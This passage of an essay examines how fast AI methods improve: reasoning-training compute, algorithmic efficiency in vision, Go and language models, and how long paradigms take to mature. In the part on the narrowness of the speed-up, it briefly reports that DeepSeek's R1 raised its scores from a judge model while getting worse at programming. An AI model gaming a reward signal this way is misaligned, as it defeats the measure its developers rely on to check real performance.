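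Compute for reasoning training then grew very fast from a low base. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, probably counting only the reasoning stage, and released it four months after the full o1. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the reasoning stage was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to spend hundreds of millions. They could move quickly because they already had the chips for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor put more compute into reinforcement learning for its programming model than had gone into pretraining it.

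Tenfold increases every few months can't last once the reasoning stage is as large as the rest of training. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the reasoning stage would reach that size within about a year, and that growth would then fall to around fourfold a year and progress might slow. The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic. He calculated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the improvement from letting a model do 100 times as much thinking.

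Ord's figure rests largely on two graphs in the o1 announcement. In one, 100 times more thinking raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more training raises it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain, so matching the first graph would take another hundredfold increase. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the graphs have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods can change the slope. In one small-scale experiment, a newer method more than doubled the slope.

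Progress in reasoning models had shown no slowdown by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The best score rose at about the same rate before GPT-5 as in the ten months after it. Either the companies found ways to keep increasing compute, or better methods made up for slower growth in compute.

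There is good evidence that methods improved. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token cost more, so the price fell only about threefold. Training data may explain part of the improvement. In 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a 2026 podcast, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra is quoted as thinking that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model 80% of the way before reinforcement learning begins. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes a newer ability of some recent models, which keep improving when they get more thinking time than they ever had on a task in training.

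By contrast, Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit the major gains of late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't tell precisely how much each change contributed, because companies increased training, let models think for longer and changed their methods all at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) doesn't try to separate these effects. The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and finds that several models without built-in chains of thought also follow the faster trend.

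The speed-up is also narrower than a single index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth consists of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, and progress on it was no faster than before. DeepSeek ran into the same limit when it trained R1 using another model to judge how helpful the answers were. R1 learned to get higher scores from that model while getting worse at programming problems, so DeepSeek used that kind of reward only in the last 400 training steps.

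## How much more efficient did each method become after it first worked?

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the progress in reasoning models came from better methods. Researchers have measured the effect of better methods more directly for image recognition, Go and ordinary language models, by working out how much less compute a later method needs to match an earlier result.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two views of what such measurements should show. On the first, people who attempt something in machine learning soon come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, at least until someone finds a new paradigm. On the second, there remain a great many improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together cut the compute needed by several factors of ten.

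Byrnes mostly holds the first view and loosely associates it with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 Christiano suggested that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the AI systems of 2017 in about three years, given that year's hardware, data and general software. They would recover almost three decades of research on methods in about 60 person-years.

Each view makes one claim about how large the remaining gains are and another about how much work is needed to find them. The two claims don't have to go together, since a method could be very wasteful at first and still be easy to improve.

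### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of published networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each one used to match AlexNet's accuracy. The table lists the networks that set a new efficiency record, with each figure relative to AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Reduction in passes through the data | Reduction in compute per pass | Total gain |
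|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months over the whole period. GoogLeNet, for example, used more than twice as much compute as AlexNet on each pass but needed only an eleventh as many passes.

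ResNet is not in the table because it set no record on this measure. When it became the standard at the end of 2015, the best saving was still GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold, and a further tenfold saving came later. Similarly, EfficientNet matched ResNet's accuracy, a harder target, with a tenth of the compute. Convolutional networks were therefore reliable and widely used well before they were efficient.

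Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to a handful of ideas, including batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between layers and choosing the right size of network for the target accuracy. Just shrinking a ResNet to match AlexNet's accuracy saved a factor of 2.1.

The total depends on details of the method. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping it there would reduce the gain to 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the parameters often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. The total also excludes any efficiency gain AlexNet itself made over earlier methods, which could have been larger than all the later gains combined.

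*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found faster progress, estimating that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The paper fits a formula to published results for more than a hundred networks, predicting accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The effect of the year, with the other two held fixed, represents better methods.

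The two studies differ mainly because they use different targets. An old network can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so a new method saves little. But the old network might never reach a hard target, however much compute it gets, and then the saving has no upper limit. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time is 7.7 months for a network that gets 60% of photographs right on its first guess, which is close to AlexNet's accuracy, but less than one month at 88%.

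They also suggest that retrained networks benefit from newer software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. This probably explains little of the difference, because Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library performs the same operations in less time.

Over the 38 months from AlexNet to ResNet, the compute needed would fall 5-fold with a halving time of 16 months and 19-fold with a halving time of nine months. The statistical estimate's interval allows anything from 3-fold to more than 700-fold, so the estimate is too uncertain to show how far AlexNet was from the limit.

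Erdil and Besiroglu use the same model to estimate how much of the improvement in accuracy came from better methods, more compute and more data. The shares depend on the order in which these are changed, so the estimates are averages over every order. Between AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet, better methods account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. This is consistent with the contest results, which suggested that methods contributed at least half. For the much larger vision transformers that came later, methods and compute each account for about 44%, and extra data for the rest.

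AlexNet used at least 30 times more compute than it needed, so the record in vision contradicts the first view on the size of the gains. It is less clear how much work the gains took, because a few small teams wrote the important papers while dozens of others were also looking for improvements.

### One developer and a fiftyfold saving in Go

Efficiency may hardly have changed between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Hernandez and Brown estimate an eightfold gain, but the two programs' game counts suggest they needed about the same amount of search to overtake AlphaGo Lee. Larger gains came from outside DeepMind.

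Facebook built an open-source copy of AlphaZero called ELF OpenGo. After two weeks on 2,000 GPUs it could beat professional players, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) recounts. That is about 74 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one GPU running for a year. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model:

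27 GPUs × 19 days ÷ 365 ≈ 1.4 GPU-years

This is about a 50-fold saving. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, is the paper's only author. Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random moves and learns from self-play, but Wu changed several parts of the training.

One change concerns how long to search before each move. AlphaZero's network learns to predict both good moves and the winner. Every search provides an example of good moves, and deeper searches provide better examples. But each game has only one winner, so learning to predict the result takes many games, and deep searches make games slow. KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest. Early in training, these used 600 and 100 simulations, for an average of

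0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations per move

It could therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that always ran 600. It trained only on positions where it had run a full search.

Wu also gave KataGo's network more to learn from each game by training it to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board at the end, as well as who will win. The ownership predictions show which part of the board the network misjudged, which the result alone can't do. If the network wrongly predicted that a player would hold one corner, the error shows up in that corner.

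A third change helps the network use information from the whole board. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about a fight in one corner takes many layers to reach the opposite corner. At a few places in the network, KataGo computes the average and maximum of each feature across the board and feeds them back into the local calculations.

To see how much each change mattered, Wu ran *ablations*, which are training runs with one component removed. The table shows how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength without each component.

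| Component removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Whole-board averages and maximums | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25× |

The gains from the six changes multiply to 9.1, which leaves a factor of about 5.5 unexplained. Wu suspects the ablations understate the gains, because they lasted only two days and several components were becoming more useful as training continued. Differences in engineering may explain some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small, fast network and enlarged it in stages, which the ablations did not test. Two of the six changes, predicting ownership and score and using Go-specific inputs, make sense only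 in Go. Together they give a factor of 2.6, and the other four give 3.6.

The fiftyfold figure also depends on comparing KataGo with ELF OpenGo. KataGo was only about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, another copy of AlphaZero that ran for years on GPU time donated by volunteers. That comparison is rough too, because early bugs slowed Leela Zero, some of its training games came from ELF OpenGo, and it ended up with a larger network.

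Recent work on chess suggests that such improvements don't always carry over to another game. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program from random moves in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. With 100,000 simulations per move, the program reached an Elo of about 3,250 on a scale based on the chess program Stockfish. Its training took 20 chip-days, compared with about 1,900 for AlphaZero's chess training. But the chips and the final strengths differ, so the ratio of chip-days doesn't measure efficiency.

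Braun tried KataGo's mixture of full and quick searches and rejected it. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are easier to learn from, so extra games helped less. The quick searches used 43% of the planned simulations but produced no examples of good moves to train on. Several other ideas also failed. One gave more simulations to positions predicted to benefit from them, but the program learned more slowly and ended up 60 to 100 Elo points behind. Another skipped about 14% of the search but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because search was seldom the bottleneck.

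In Go, the second view was right that a working method can waste a lot of compute, but wrong about how much work it would take to fix that. If Wu had worked full time from AlphaZero's publication to the November 2020 version of the KataGo paper, that would be just under three person-years, though Wu also borrowed some ideas, including one from an earlier Facebook program, and could compare results with Leela Zero's public ones.

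### Where is language models' 22,000-fold gain?

The largest published estimate of this kind is for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

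Nobody has observed a gain that large. Ho and colleagues note that their data don't include even a 10,000-fold saving. Nobody trained a 2014 design with roughly 2023 levels of compute, which would have been needed to find one. Ho and colleagues also warn that some new methods may help only large models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the gain experimentally by training small transformers with modern components, swapping in older ones and measuring how much more compute the older versions needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also trained an *LSTM*, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale.

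Multiplying the savings from each separate change would have given a 21.7-fold saving, nearly three times the actual figure. Improvements often overlap, so multiplying separately measured gains, including KataGo's, may overstate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues then added other people's estimates for three things they had not tested. Better training data might save a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, a factor of 2. This brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

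They argue that most of the missing gain appears only at large scale. To match a small transformer, their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match a larger and better one, it needed 29 times as much. (Epoch AI's essay on the subject gives 6.3 and 26, apparently from an earlier version of the experiment.) Suppose that the small transformer costs 1 unit of compute and the larger one costs 30:

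- matching the small transformer with an LSTM costs 1 × 7.9 ≈ 8 units
- matching the larger one costs 30 × 29 = 870 units

The transformer's saving has nearly quadrupled, although its design is the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the saving was about 77-fold at the compute leading developers used in 2017.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour parameters over text. A DeepMind team showed in 2022 that the two should grow together, an approach called *Chinchilla* scaling after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. Both approaches perform about equally well for models as small as Kaplan's, but the older one wastes more compute as models grow.

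At a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gains at

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

This is within a factor of about 6.5 of Ho and colleagues' figure. Better data or the many small improvements that nobody has tested could explain the difference.

If this is right, efficiency can improve steadily with hardly any new ideas. A company could train the same type of transformer every year, with about four times as much compute each time. The transformer's efficiency would then rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to the previous year's transformer.

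The 352-fold estimate is an extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimate assumes that a trend seen in tiny models continues across several more powers of ten. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer is only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3 to 46. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows, but its size in 2023 is very uncertain.

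### Byrnes's reading and the 600-fold cheaper GPT-2

Byrnes thinks these results support the first view. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the core learning method have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Thousands of researchers have worked on language models in that time, so if they found only this much, there was probably not much left to find.

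He checks this against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model as good as GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, in three hours and for $73, nearly 600 times less than GPT-2's $43,000. Byrnes suggests that the saving might divide up as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (software better fitted to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

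Only the first number has independent support. Epoch AI finds that computation per dollar improves by 30% a year, which compounds to about sixfold over seven years. Byrnes chose the other numbers to be plausible and to give the right total. The breakdown shows that his view is consistent with nanochat, but other breakdowns would fit equally well.

One reader of the post listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and said that one of them, a new way of adjusting parameters called Muon, saves a factor of two by itself. Another thought that such small experiments could easily miss the benefits of newer methods. Byrnes originally estimated the gain at 3- to 5-fold, then raised the estimate to 10-fold after comments like these.

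Commenters also disputed what should count. Byrnes leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback and reasoning training because he thinks "efficiency" poorly describes what they add. One reader replied that a small model with this training can match a much larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain like any other. The reader would also count synthetic training data as an improvement in method, since AlphaGo Zero produced all of its own data by self-play. This is the strongest of the objections because, by Epoch AI's estimate, reasoning training alone was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. Including it would raise Byrnes's total from about tenfold to about a hundredfold.

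Estimates that include such training are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels, compared with Ho and colleagues' rate of about 3 a year. MIRI expected a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, so its estimate is very uncertain.

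In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a more moderate guess of about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks even that is too high as a long-run rate, because it would compound to 16,000-fold in seven years, and he suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and see its utilisation drop from 60% to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record this recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider has already counted all the new chips as extra compute. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that earlier rates may have been lower.

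*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) helps explain why the estimates differ so much. It analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Efficiency has improved much faster at matching last year's best model than at building this year's.

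Distillation is probably part of the reason, since Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of the developers' advantages. Any saving from distillation requires that someone has already trained the teacher, so it does little to help the first team that reaches a new level of ability.

The evidence from language models supports the first view if one counts only improvements to the core learning method within the transformer paradigm. If one also counts improvements in data and in the training that follows pretraining, the gains are much larger, and they took thousands of people to produce, as the second view predicts. Byrnes calls the evidence weak either way and says he had not checked the record in image recognition, which fits his view less well.

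### What a team without much compute could have found

In image recognition, a university group could have found nearly all of the gains. Matching AlexNet took about a week on two gaming GPUs in 2012, and less time with every improvement, so testing an idea took little compute. EfficientNet is the main exception because it came from an automated search over many possible networks, which takes far more compute than training one. But researchers had already cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold by hand, and the search cut it by only a further factor of 1.8.

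KataGo needed more hardware, but a small company could still afford it. Wu reports ten comparison runs of about two days each. If these used as many GPUs as the main run, they took about 1.5 GPU-years in total, roughly as much as training the final program. It is harder to judge whether anyone could have started at this level of efficiency, because Wu already knew from DeepMind's papers that self-play would reach superhuman strength. A team with 27 GPUs in 2015 would have had to invent the improvements before seeing the basic method succeed.

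A small team could have recognised that the transformer was better, even if it lacked the compute to train the models that benefit most. The transformer's inventors needed only eight GPUs to beat the best translation systems, and Hernandez and Brown estimate that it matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that, for language models, a shortage of compute makes the best ideas hard to recognise as well as to use, because a small test may show only a modest benefit. But they detected the transformer's growing advantage with models that would fit on a phone, which partly contradicts their conclusion.

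The Chinchilla correction would have been much harder for a small team to find. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistake partly to the small size of the models they had studied, and those were already larger than most university groups could train. Finding the right balance between parameters and text meant training and comparing many large models. A small team would probably have made the same mistake, but it would have done almost no harm at the scale the team could train.

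## How far do the numbers depend on which cases are chosen and where the clock starts?

Three of the four methods described so far took almost exactly three years to mature. The person-years in the table are generous estimates for the people named on the main papers and leave out everyone whose earlier work those people used.

| Method | Start and end | Months | People | Growth in training compute | Teams |
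|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | AlexNet, September 2012, to ResNet, December 2015 | 38 | 21 authors, up to 22 person-years | 21-fold | 5 laboratories, among dozens of contest entrants |
| Neural networks for Go | Move predictors, December 2014, to AlphaZero, December 2017 | 36 | Core team of about 12; 24–53 person-years | 300- to 14,000-fold | 2 at the start, then mainly DeepMind |
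| Transformer language models | Transformer, June 2017, to GPT-3, May 2020 | 35 | 8 authors at Google, then up to 47 person-years at OpenAI | 14,000- to 30,000-fold | 2 |
| Reasoning models | o1-preview, September 2024, to DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 | Core team of 18, about 6 person-years, plus over 170 others | Unknown | 2 |

The compute range for Go is wide because one training detail is ambiguous. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe one of the two networks that start the count. It has 630 million connections, so learning from one position takes about 3.8 billion operations. They trained 50 copies in parallel for 25 passes through 27.4 million positions, then one copy for three more. If the 50 copies shared those 25 passes, the total is

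27.4 million × 28 × 3.8 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

If each copy made 25 passes of its own, the total is about 45 times higher. AlphaZero's Go training used roughly 4 × 10²² operations, which is 14,000 times the lower total or 300 times the higher one.

Whether to count self-play matters about as much. Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, while an older analysis, *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, gives about 2 × 10²³.

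Even so, compute grew several hundred times more for language models than for image recognition over nearly the same number of months, which is a reason to doubt that any common process set the pace.

### Moving the start and the end

The next table recalculates each duration, changing one date at a time.

| Method | As counted | With an earlier start | With a later end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 38 months | 26 years, from the 1989 postal-code network | 59 months, to SENet |
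| Go | 36 months | About 11 years, from tree search in 2006 | 59 months, to MuZero |
| Language models | 35 months | 68 months, from attention in translation in 2014 | 65 months, to ChatGPT |
| Reasoning models | 4 months | 3 years, from prompting in early 2022 | 10 months, to Olympiad gold |

With a later endpoint, the three older methods take about five years instead of three, and their times are still fairly similar. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post about how soon a successor to language models might appear, also counts five years to ChatGPT and attributes most of them to scaling up.

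With an earlier start, the same three cases range from under six years to 26. There is a reasonable argument for starting in 1989, because on handwriting the method went from demonstration to everyday use in well under ten years. Banks were using the networks by the mid-1990s, and at one point the networks handled more than 10% of all American cheques, according to a book that Understanding AI quotes. The method failed on larger and more complex images because researchers lacked the chips and labelled photographs to train big enough networks. The 38 months from AlexNet to ResNet measure how long the method took to mature a second time, on a harder task.

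Go has a similar prehistory. Plaat writes that the idea of judging positions by random play went almost unused for ten years, until tree search made it work in 2006. Programs then improved quickly to 2–3 dan, which Plaat calls weak master level. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) starts its history of computer Go even earlier, with a 1970 dissertation by Albert Zobrist.

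Convolutional networks for Go date from 1994. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and a colleague trained one with a single hidden layer, which predicted 34.6% of expert moves but could not play at a reasonable level. Six years later Sutskever, Maddison and two colleagues used 12 layers and predicted 55%. Their smallest network, with three layers, won 3.4% of its games against the free program GnuGo, and their largest won 97.2%. The basic idea was twenty years old when faster chips made it worth trying at that size.

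The close agreement at three years also depends on the choice of end points. For images, the end point could be Google's batch-normalised networks (29 months), ResNet (38) or SENet (59). For Go, it could be AlphaGo Zero (34), AlphaZero (36) or MuZero (59). For language models, it could be GPT-2 (20), GPT-3 (35), ChatGPT (65) or GPT-4 (69). Of the 36 possible combinations, only the one in the first table puts all three methods within three months of each other.

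Each of those end points was chosen for a separate reason, but knowing the dates beforehand could have influenced the choices. The match is probably a coincidence. It is safer to say only that once one of these three methods had clearly beaten its rivals on a hard task, it took about two to six years to mature.

### Methods that took longer or never arrived

All four main cases are well known because the methods became standard. A method that stalls never matures, so it has no duration to record, and a list of finished cases will look faster than the full set of promising starts. Here are seven other cases, five of them slow or unsuccessful.

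| Method | First striking result | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | October 1986 | AlexNet, September 2012 | 26 years |
| Self-driving cars | October 2005 | Driverless taxis open to the public in one area, October 2020 | 15 years |
| Generative adversarial networks | June 2014 | StyleGAN's realistic faces, December 2018 | 54 months |
| Capsule networks | October 2017 | Never became standard | None |
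| State-space models | October 2021 | Rivalled transformers without replacing them | Unfinished |
| Neural networks for protein structure | December 2018 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | 23 months |
| Diffusion image models | June 2020 | Stable Diffusion, April 2022 | 22 months |

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, a procedure that works backwards through a network to find how each parameter should change. In 2008, a computer science student at Princeton, who later wrote Understanding AI's history of the period, left a lecture thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Epoch AI estimates that the 1986 network took 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP to train, so AlexNet used about 700 million times as much compute.

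A reader of that history argued that the sceptics had been right, because the separate parts of AlexNet didn't work until someone combined them. I find this persuasive. No team could have built AlexNet in 1990, because it also needed chips and data that did not yet exist.

Self-driving cars are an application rather than a paradigm, but they show how long it can take to turn a working demonstration into a public service. In October 2005 a Stanford team's car drove itself over a 132-mile desert course and won a US government race. Google started a self-driving project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. A car has to handle rare situations as well as ordinary ones, and the Go programs that lost to deliberately strange play had trouble with the rare ones.

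In a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, one network makes images, another tries to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. Training is unstable because learning breaks down if either network gets too far ahead. The chip maker Nvidia produced convincing faces with StyleGAN four and a half years after the first GAN. Epoch AI's compute figure for StyleGAN, 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, can't be right, because the eight GPUs it lists would have done that much computation in well under an hour. Its figure for StyleGAN3, from June 2021, is 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 4,600 times the original GAN's. By then OpenAI had shown that diffusion models could make better images.

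A very strong team at Google, Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton, designed capsule networks to represent an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. Their 2017 network was very good at reading handwritten digits, including overlapping ones. But on a standard set of small colour photographs, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, while a single 110-layer ResNet had reached 6.43% two years earlier. Capsule networks were also slow to run, and they never caught on.

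*State-space models* keep a running summary of a text, as recurrent networks do, but update it by a rule simple enough to compute in parallel during training. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length. The first prominent one, Stanford's S4, was trained on eight chips and handled sequences of 16,000 steps on which transformers had done no better than chance. A reader commenting on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* listed Mamba, a later state-space model, among several designs that match transformers but don't substantially beat them. This is weak evidence, and the largest developers never gave these designs as much compute as transformers. Still, a new method can work well and fail to replace the old one because the old one is good enough.

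### Two more quick successes

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley made the method work well in June 2020. Two OpenAI researchers improved it in May 2021. In December 2021, five researchers in Germany and at the company Runway published a version that needs much less computation because it works on compressed images. Stable Diffusion, from April 2022, uses that version.

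Ten authors working full time for all 22 months would have put in about 18 person-years. Epoch AI's figures imply that compute rose 640-fold, from 7.8 × 10¹⁹ to 5.0 × 10²² FLOP, and that the final model used 256 chips. But other researchers had proposed diffusion models in 2015, and counting from then would give seven years instead of 22 months.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold won a contest for predicting protein shapes in December 2018. AlphaFold 2 won the next one, in November 2020, with predictions that were often nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements. Its paper names 34 people, so two years of full-time work by all of them would be 68 person-years. Training compute rose only about 30-fold, from 1.0 × 10²⁰ to 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepMind replaced most of the design, so one could fairly call AlphaFold 2 a new method rather than a mature form of the old one.

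Both durations shrink to about ten months if we use the dates in Epoch AI's database. It dates the first diffusion model to June 2021, a year after the paper appeared, and the first AlphaFold to its journal publication in January 2020.

### What a handful of cases can support

All four methods in the table of main cases matured within four years. That would be weak evidence that methods generally mature this fast, even if someone had picked the four at random. If only 47% of methods matured within four years, four randomly picked methods would still all do so about 5% of the time.

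With the seven extra cases, six of eleven (55%) matured within four years. Even if the eleven were a random sample, the 95% interval on the true share would run from 23% to 83%. They aren't random, since the five slow cases are there because they came readily to mind. Adding five more abandoned ideas would lower the share to 38%, and such ideas are easy to find. Of the eleven entries for October and November 2017 on Epoch AI's list of notable systems, two are versions of AlphaGo, and several others, such as PhraseCond and DCN+, were refinements of reading systems that transformers soon made obsolete.

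The cases aren't independent either. Sutskever worked on AlexNet, one of the first Go networks and the GPT models. Maddison and colleagues cite the success of AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet as their reason for expecting deep networks to work in Go. Clark and Storkey had much the same idea at the same time in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), and were also encouraged by results in image and speech recognition. Progress in one field sped up progress in the next, so the three older cases provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would.

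Leaving out failed methods matters less for some forecasts than for others. Byrnes starts the clock when a method is already doing something impressive and assumes that it will lead to superintelligence. Given that assumption, past successes are the right comparison. Someone who wants to predict whether an exciting new demonstration will matter in three years needs the failures too, because nobody can yet tell whether the new method will succeed.

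An Astral Codex Ten post forecasts the next AI breakthrough from only a few dates. It uses *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has a *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*) chance of lasting *t* more. The transformer has gone nine years without a successor of equal importance. The chance of three more such years is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor within three years. Counting from the start of modern deep learning in 2010 gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years.

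The post also lists reasoning models, from 2024, as a landmark. If they count as the most recent new paradigm, two years have passed, and the same rule gives a 25% chance of another within eight months. The estimate depends almost entirely on what counts as a paradigm. The rule estimates only when a new paradigm will arrive, not how long it will take to mature.

### Jumps in other technologies

A much larger collection of cases comes from outside AI. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, from the heights of buildings to the power of explosives. The group gathered around ninety suggestions, many from people who answered its requests online (AI Impacts, 2019).

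For each trend, the researchers worked out how many years early each new record came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A jump to 800 units now would be 100 years of progress in five, so it would be 95 years early. The researchers called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

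*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events caused large, robust jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and a new family of superconductors. Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess, had even a moderate one.

The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points with AlexNet in 2012. At the earlier rate, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years, so AlexNet came about three years early. This estimate is very rough because only two earlier contests define the trend. AlexNet also shows that a method can mature fast without causing a large jump in the measure people are watching.

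The 32% is too high for technology in general because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50. The two studies count different things, but the fourfold gap suggests that the choice of cases can matter a lot.

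Starting the clock when a method first beats its rivals leaves out the years it spent improving beforehand. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ships, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped, but aeroplanes had already been improving for sixteen years. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was about as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but couldn't fly far enough to compete. Convolutional networks had also been improving for at least sixteen years before AlexNet.

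Progress after the first success varied a great deal. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that lost all electrical resistance at around 30 kelvin, roughly the limit that theory had seemed to allow. Related materials raised the record above 90 kelvin the next year and to about 125 by 1988. But the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858 after about a month of use, and it took eight years to get another one working, mostly for lack of support.

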